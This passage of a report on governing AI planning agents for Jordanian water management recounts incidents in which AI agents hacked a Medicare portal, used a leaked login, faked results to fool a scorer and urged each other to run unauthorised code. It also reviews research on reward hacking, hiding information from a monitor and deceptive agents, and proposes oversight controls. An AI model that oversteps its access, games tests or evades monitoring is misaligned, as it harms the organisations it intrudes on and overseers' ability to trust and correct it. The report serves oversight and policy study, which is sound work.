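Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and agreed the inquiry's seven questions with the company, which had asked for one of them. But OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse about 1,300 logs. About 7% of these contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. The inquiry did not examine how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports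 that METR wants future investigations to examine this and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the internal model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and tightened its security. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

### The Medicare statistics portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

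The known harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. It also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

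OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. It did not tell the portal's operator until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and then only by emailing a public address for security tips. Staff saw the message a day and a half later. OpenAI said the delay was because it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

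The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which describes over-persistence fairly. The agent was seeking data for a report, and nothing suggests that it was trying to gain lasting control. It may have mistaken the refusals for technical faults, since the portal exists to give researchers statistics, but this is less convincing because it had just tried to get non-public data elsewhere. The set-up also contributed, because this internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and the portal was outdated.

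Early official statements understated the wider activity. In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agents' contact with three other Australian sites, including the Institute's, as "entirely normal". The documents released in November record the failed attempt to get non-public data there. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, some of it non-public.

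### Comparing the explanations

The table shows how well each explanation fits the main incident in each case.

| Case | Resource-seeking | Over-persistence | Misread scope | Faulty set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Strongest of the four | Little sign | Unlikely, since no task needed mining | Weak containment |
| GitHub post | None | Strong | Possible | Conflicting instructions |
| Hugging Face | Some, for access and credentials | Strong | Weak, since many agents noted the limit | Strong, with many unsolved tasks |
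| Medicare | Data only | Strong | Possible but doubtful | Missing safeguards |

Persistence explains more of this behaviour than power-seeking does. That is only partly reassuring, because developers train agents to be persistent. An agent that gave up at the first error message would be of little use for a long task such as a water plan.

### How common this is

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. In October, it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for more incidents. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, but the company told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government sites.

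These numbers do not give a useful rate. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but many of them may have had no internet access or never met a refusal. More than one agent may have attacked some of the 100 affected organisations, and the search was not finished. A water agency needs to know how often an agent that meets a refusal tries to get around it, and that rate is largely unknown for ordinary use.

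Even a low rate could matter. Suppose 20 utilities refuse an agent's request for data, and the agent has a 1% chance of trying to get around each refusal. The chance that it tries at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The Hugging Face attack cannot be used to estimate how often agents generally go beyond their task. As the attack grew, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in, but they were taking a hacking test with safeguards off and could see others cheating. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, which is plausible, but the company is judging its own products. None of the agents in these cases had a public-policy goal, so the cases also cannot show what an agent would do with a ministry's budget and several years to use it.

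### What carries over to water data

A water agent would not be told to hack anything, but it would often need data that it could not get. Two smaller incidents at OpenAI in May 2026 are closer to that situation than the hacking test is. In the first, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task impossible without OpenAI intending it. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break into the internal package service to get online. A few days later, another agent used a stranger's leaked login to look for a missing file of protein data.

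An agent asked to find Jordan's licensed wells could face the same choice if the ministry kept the list private and someone had leaked a password online. The ministry may have good reasons to keep it private, such as protecting farmers' records or the locations of pumping stations. If a Jordanian ministry's agent broke into a neighbouring country's river database, that country might reasonably see it as spying.

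The overload of OpenAI's package service in July shows that agents can do harm without stealing anything. A small utility's website might fail under far fewer automated requests, and residents may need that site to report a burst water main.

Using several agents also adds the risk that one will treat another's message as permission. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes to do so. A lead agent that told a worker agent to get the well records by midnight could create similar pressure without mentioning hacking.

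The utility might never notice that an agent had gone beyond its task. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without the company's email. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a ministry's agent stayed within its limits.

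## Ways to limit and supervise a planning agent

Many of the agents at Hugging Face knowingly broke their instructions, so a ministry can't rely on instructions alone to control an agent. It should still start with the wording of the goal, because that is the easiest thing to change.

### Giving the goal an end

A ministry could replace "Reduce water scarcity in Jordan" with a much narrower goal:

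> By 30 June 2027, draft a repair plan for each of the ten districts of Amman that lose the most water. Each plan should cut its district's losses by 20% in the utility's hydraulic model. Use only the utility's records and public websites, and spend no more than $2,000. Stop when the chief engineer accepts the plans, the money runs out or the deadline passes. Then list anything unfinished.

The 20% threshold and the deadline give the agent less reason to gather extra resources or seek influence over next year's budget. The budget caps the agent's spending, and the stopping rule lets a person decide when the work is good enough. Without that rule, the agent could keep checking its results forever, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does.

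Agents in the open-world trials did best on tasks with a definite end. This is some evidence that such goals help agents finish, but not that they make agents less likely to seek resources. If a ministry renewed the goal every six months for an agent that keeps its notes, the agent would have a reason to plan beyond each deadline, which could undo the benefit of a definite end.

A hard spending limit can also stop work that is going well. With a limit of $200, the agent that published an iPhone app would have run out of money after five hours of checking whether Apple had approved the app. A warning at half the budget would have given someone a chance to make the checks less frequent.

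### Choosing from ordinary plans

Even with a bounded goal, an agent can choose an extreme method. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, proposed a way to limit this in her 2016 paper on "quantilizers". While a maximiser picks the plan with the highest score, a quantilizer ranks the plans that people would ordinarily consider and picks at random from the best fraction, q.

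Suppose an agent is choosing among 1,000 ordinary water plans, and the one that scores highest, because it is cheap, would poison an aquifer. A maximiser would always choose that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose at random from the top 10%, or 100 plans, so it would pick the harmful one only 1% of the time.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. A quantilizer can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, so if harm is never negative,

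expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

If the ordinary expected harm is 0.001 and q is 0.1, the limit is 0.01. Reducing q to 0.01 would probably produce a better plan but raise the limit to 0.1. The rule holds even if nobody can tell which plan is harmful, so it is useful when people don't fully understand the risks.

The main weakness of a quantilizer is that it relies on ordinary plans being safe. Ordinary water plans often aren't, since governments subsidise drip irrigation without capping consumption. If 8% of ordinary plans would drain an aquifer and all of them ranked in the best tenth, the quantilizer would choose one of them 80% of the time. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. If an agent made 100 choices, each with expected harm limited to 0.01, the limit on total expected harm would be 1.

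People can approximate a quantilizer by asking a language model for ten plans and keeping the best. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as in a single draft, so the limit is the same as for q = 0.1. But the "ordinary" plans are now whatever the model tends to write, and nobody knows how harmful those are on average.

### Separating proposals, decisions and actions

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether one agent should do the whole job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he argues that researchers should base their expectations on existing AI systems, some of which outperform people at particular tasks. He proposes a collection of AI services, each with a limited job, as an alternative to a single superintelligent agent.

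In later work, Drexler calls for important tasks to be handled by "open agencies", which combine human guidance with AI planning. For Jordan, several models could draft plans, while others looked for errors and estimated who would gain or lose. Officials would choose a plan, and separate agents would carry out narrow parts of it. The model that proposed a cap on pumping would have no access to the wells, and the agent that ordered meters could not change the cap. Each model or agent would only have to behave acceptably in its own role, which is easier to check than whether one agent behaves well in every situation.

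How much this helps depends on whether the parts make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious errors independently, together they miss only 4%. If they run on the same model and miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Drexler has argued that collusion tends to break down among systems that differ in training and role and do not remember earlier dealings. The Hugging Face agents had few such differences, because most ran on one model and all could use the same message board.

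A reviewer also needs the power to make the planner address criticism. In trials by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents mostly answered their AI reviewer by adding caveats. If officials accepted nearly everything the planner proposed, the planner would control the outcome even without access to pumps or money.

### Checking small steps

Officials could try to understand a long plan by checking it in small pieces. Factored cognition, which the non-profit Ought developed, divides a hard question into parts that people can answer without seeing the whole. For example, "Is this cap on pumping low enough?" could become separate questions about rainfall, recharge and each group of wells.

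Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries until it had covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading everything. But people who had read the books rated only about 5% of the final summaries as highly as the average human-written one, and many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. The model was a version of GPT-3, and current models would probably do much better. Still, the experiment shows that a process can lose the overall meaning even when its steps are reasonable.

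Acceptable steps can also add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose an aquifer can supply another 5 million cubic metres a year, and 80 farms each apply to pump 100,000. Each application uses 2% of the spare water, so a reviewer who sees it alone might reasonably approve it. Together, the farms would pump 8 million. Reviewers would catch this mistake with a shared water account, but only if someone had thought to create one.

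Someone could also hide a harmful purpose by splitting the task into separate requests. Requests for the locations of pumping stations, their staffing hours and the age of their control software each look like maintenance work. A person who saw all three might suspect an attack. Small steps make review easier, but someone also has to see the whole request and know who will use the answers.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

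Even if reviewers can judge each step, training may teach an agent to use one step to make a later test easier. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs to combine at least two steps to get a high reward for something its designers did not want. For example, a water agent might write an easy leak test, then receive a reward when its poor repair passes.

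Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages actions that maximise

immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, instead maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. It gains nothing in training from setting up a trick that pays off several steps later.

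The researchers first tested MONA with a small Gemini model that had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. They told the model to start as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They rewarded it for correct tests, without checking whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the model earned a lower measured reward but did better on hidden, higher-quality tests.

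In a second experiment, the model rewrote made-up loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject them. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. A second model checked every summary for mentions of nationality and flagged almost none. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model did about as well as possible without it.

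The third experiment was a grid game in which a program earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view to score twice, while the MONA version pushed in one block as intended.

In the loan task, MONA stopped working when approval was based on letting another copy of the model finish the job and scoring the result. The model again used tone to pass on nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good in advance, rather than on what happens afterwards.

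These experiments are good evidence that the method works in small, artificial settings, but the language-model tasks had only two steps. MONA can't prevent a trick that takes one step, such as a memo that persuades an official with a false claim. If officials wrongly believe that drip irrigation always leaves more water for others, an agent trained with MONA would learn to keep recommending it. The method may also stop an agent from learning excellent strategies that no overseer recognises. Farquhar and colleagues think that today's systems probably don't need MONA, and they advise developers to improve monitoring first.

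### How well people review an agent's work

All of these measures depend on someone judging plans or steps correctly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested people's judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about a long text or the computer programs they wrote. The training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. After it, people accepted incorrect work more often, by about 24 percentage points for the text questions and 18 for the programs.

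The reviewers had little time, and an engineer with a week to study a repair plan would probably do better. But officials often have little time too. Reading an agent's 300-step log would take ten hours at two minutes a step, and checking some steps would require a calculation or a phone call. A clear report can also contain weak results, as AQUAH's flood reports did.

People who are often asked for approval can start giving it out of habit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This suggests that a rare dangerous request would arrive among many that people were used to approving. It doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

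AI can help reviewers find errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues found that people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws. A ministry could give its reviewers a model's criticisms of a water plan, preferably from a different model than the one that wrote the plan.

### Approvals, budgets and access for the Jordan plan

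A ministry can save its reviewers' time for the steps that people can't easily undo. If 20 of an agent's 300 steps are irreversible and each review takes half an hour, reviewing only those 20 takes 10 hours instead of 150. The harness should hold each irreversible action until the right person approves it, and the agent should have no way to approve its own requests.

Four sub-tasks from the Jordan tree need quite different permissions:

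| Sub-task | What the agent can do alone | What needs approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Rank districts by water lost | Read meter records and draft a ranking | Using the ranking to decide on repairs | A utility engineer |
| C2. Repair the worst districts first | Collect quotes and draft work orders | Every purchase and valve closure | A purchasing officer and an engineer |
| D2. Cap consumption in each basin | Estimate the effects of several caps | The cap and any exceptions | Public authorities with the legal power |
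| E1. Set one budget for money and power | Compare versions of the budget | The final amounts | The government and parliament |

The agent needs only a read-only login to rank the districts. An engineer could check the raw readings for a few districts, including one the agent ranked low, before anyone spends money based on the list, while mistakes are still easy to correct.

The repairs need more control. Suppose the agent wants to order pipes for $9,900. The purchasing officer should see the supplier, the price, the district and the evidence for the repair on one page. The approval should cover only that order and expire after two weeks, because prices and priorities change. The payment system should limit total spending as well as the size of each order, since 50 orders of $9,900 would each stay under a $10,000 cap but together cost $495,000. An engineer should approve each valve closure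 separately, after checking when the neighbourhood next expects water.

The agent should only prepare options for the cap on consumption. It could estimate how each cap would affect farms and the aquifer, but it should not be able to issue licences or notify farmers. For the budget, it could show what would happen if the National Water Carrier opened two years late. It should have no access to the ministry's accounts while it does this, because comparing budgets doesn't require moving money.

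*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A water utility could use an identifier to see that a request came from the ministry's agent, and a log to find out who had approved it. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and somebody has to read it. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach but found it only in a later review.

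Restrictions can also make a task impossible, and impossible tasks have led agents at OpenAI to break rules. If an agent needs a list of well licences but isn't allowed to see it, the acceptance test should pass an honest report that the agent could not get the list. Otherwise the agent can pass only by getting around the restriction or inventing the data.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these controls compulsory for high-risk systems. These include "safety components" in the supply of water, which must have automatic logs and human oversight. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030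 in any case.

The category is fairly narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines, says that a system qualifies only if it is a safety component, helps run a covered service and belongs to an operator that the authorities have designated as critical. The European Commission gives as examples an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. The draft excludes tools that only provide information or improve efficiency.

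An agent that ranks leaks or drafts a tariff would therefore probably fall outside the category. A controller like WaterAdmin is harder to classify. The 2026 regulation excludes systems used solely for efficiency and other purposes unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. WaterAdmin saves energy, but if it failed, pressure could fall low enough for dirty water to seep into the pipes.

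A company probably couldn't avoid the rules by adding a human approver or dividing the work among agents. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines a system can still be high-risk if a human is involved, and Arthur Cox reports that they also cover linked agents whose actions serve a high-risk purpose. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wrote its water examples before the July amendment. Secure Privacy (2026) expected a final version by the end of 2026.

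The Act would not normally apply to an agent that a utility uses only in Jordan, although the ministry could put similar requirements in its contracts. The Act's water category also concerns physical safety, so a plan could pass every safety check and still take water from people who have a good claim to it.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, want much stricter rules for "long-term planning agents". They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, because people might interfere with its plan. They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the research centre where Cohen worked,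 adds that a test of whether an agent would escape human control might have to give it a real chance to escape.

Cohen and colleagues propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners, controlling the resources needed to make them, and making reporting mandatory. The ban would matter for a future system that pursued lower water scarcity until 2040 by whatever means it expected to work. A model that drafts options for officials and then stops is much less like the systems they fear.

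The Hugging Face agents partly support the argument, since they changed their behaviour because they believed a scorer was reading their logs. But they also described the attack openly in their written reasoning, which is evidence that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour in today's agents. A more capable agent might hide it better. The hardest part of the proposal is deciding which agents count as "sufficiently capable", especially if regulators can't trust the tests.

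*Position* (2025) accepts much of this concern but proposes regulating agents by how many actions they can take in a row on their own, instead of by the computing power used to build them. A ministry could do this by requiring a person to approve the agent's work after every 50 actions. But an agent that controls a pumping station can do serious harm in one action, so the ministry would also need to limit what the agent can access.

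*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how much agency a system has and setting a legal limit, much as governments set emission standards. This would allow less capable planners, but the limit's effectiveness would depend on how accurate the measurement is. An agent that could fool a safety test might also appear to have less agency than it does.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. Under this rule, an agent could still write a reservoir forecast in a closed environment. The rule works only if the limits hold, and several of OpenAI's agents found ways around theirs.

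*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also singles out long-term planning as dangerous, because any plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time. It proposes "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would explain and predict instead of acting. Such a system could predict how farmers would respond to a cap on water use, and officials would decide whether to impose one. But if a ministry connected those predictions to software that acted on them automatically, the combined system would be an agent.

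A ministry using current agents can enforce limits on access and spending itself, which makes them more practical than waiting for a ban. But they would be a weak defence against the kind of system Cohen and colleagues have in mind, which might persuade officials to remove them.

### Who decides about water rights

Under Jordan's Water Authority Law of 1988, the country's water belongs to the state, and people may use it only as the law allows. The authorities that license wells therefore have to decide who may pump and how much, within laws that parliament passes and courts interpret. Jordan also has to negotiate with its neighbours over rivers and aquifers that cross its borders. An agent has no authority to make these decisions, however good its forecasts are.

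Better planning can't settle these decisions because plans that meet the same target can treat people very differently. Jordan would have to cut groundwater pumping by 265 million cubic metres a year to reach the safe limit. Using the earlier assumption that farm wells pump 270 million of the total, the government could share the cut in at least two ways:

| | Cut from farm wells | Cut from other wells | Total pumping afterwards |
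|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage for everyone | 105 million m³ | 160 million m³ | 418 million m³ |
| Farms take the whole cut | 265 million m³ | None | 418 million m³ |

The first plan would take 39% from every user, while the second would take 98% of the farms' well water. An agent could estimate the lost harvests and the hours without running water under each plan. More data would improve those estimates but would not settle how many hours of water in Amman justify the loss of a family's orchard. That is a choice about whose losses matter more, which is part of what makes the problem wicked.

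Some people might trust an agent more than a government that favours well-connected landowners. An agent could help by showing who gains from each exception to the cap, but someone would still have to tell it how to weigh farmers' incomes against household supply. If the ministry hid that choice in the agent's instructions, the people who lost water would find it harder to challenge. A minister has to defend a decision in parliament, and a farmer can take a licensing authority to court. The ministry should therefore publish the options and the assumptions behind them before it decides, so that farmers and residents can dispute the figures.
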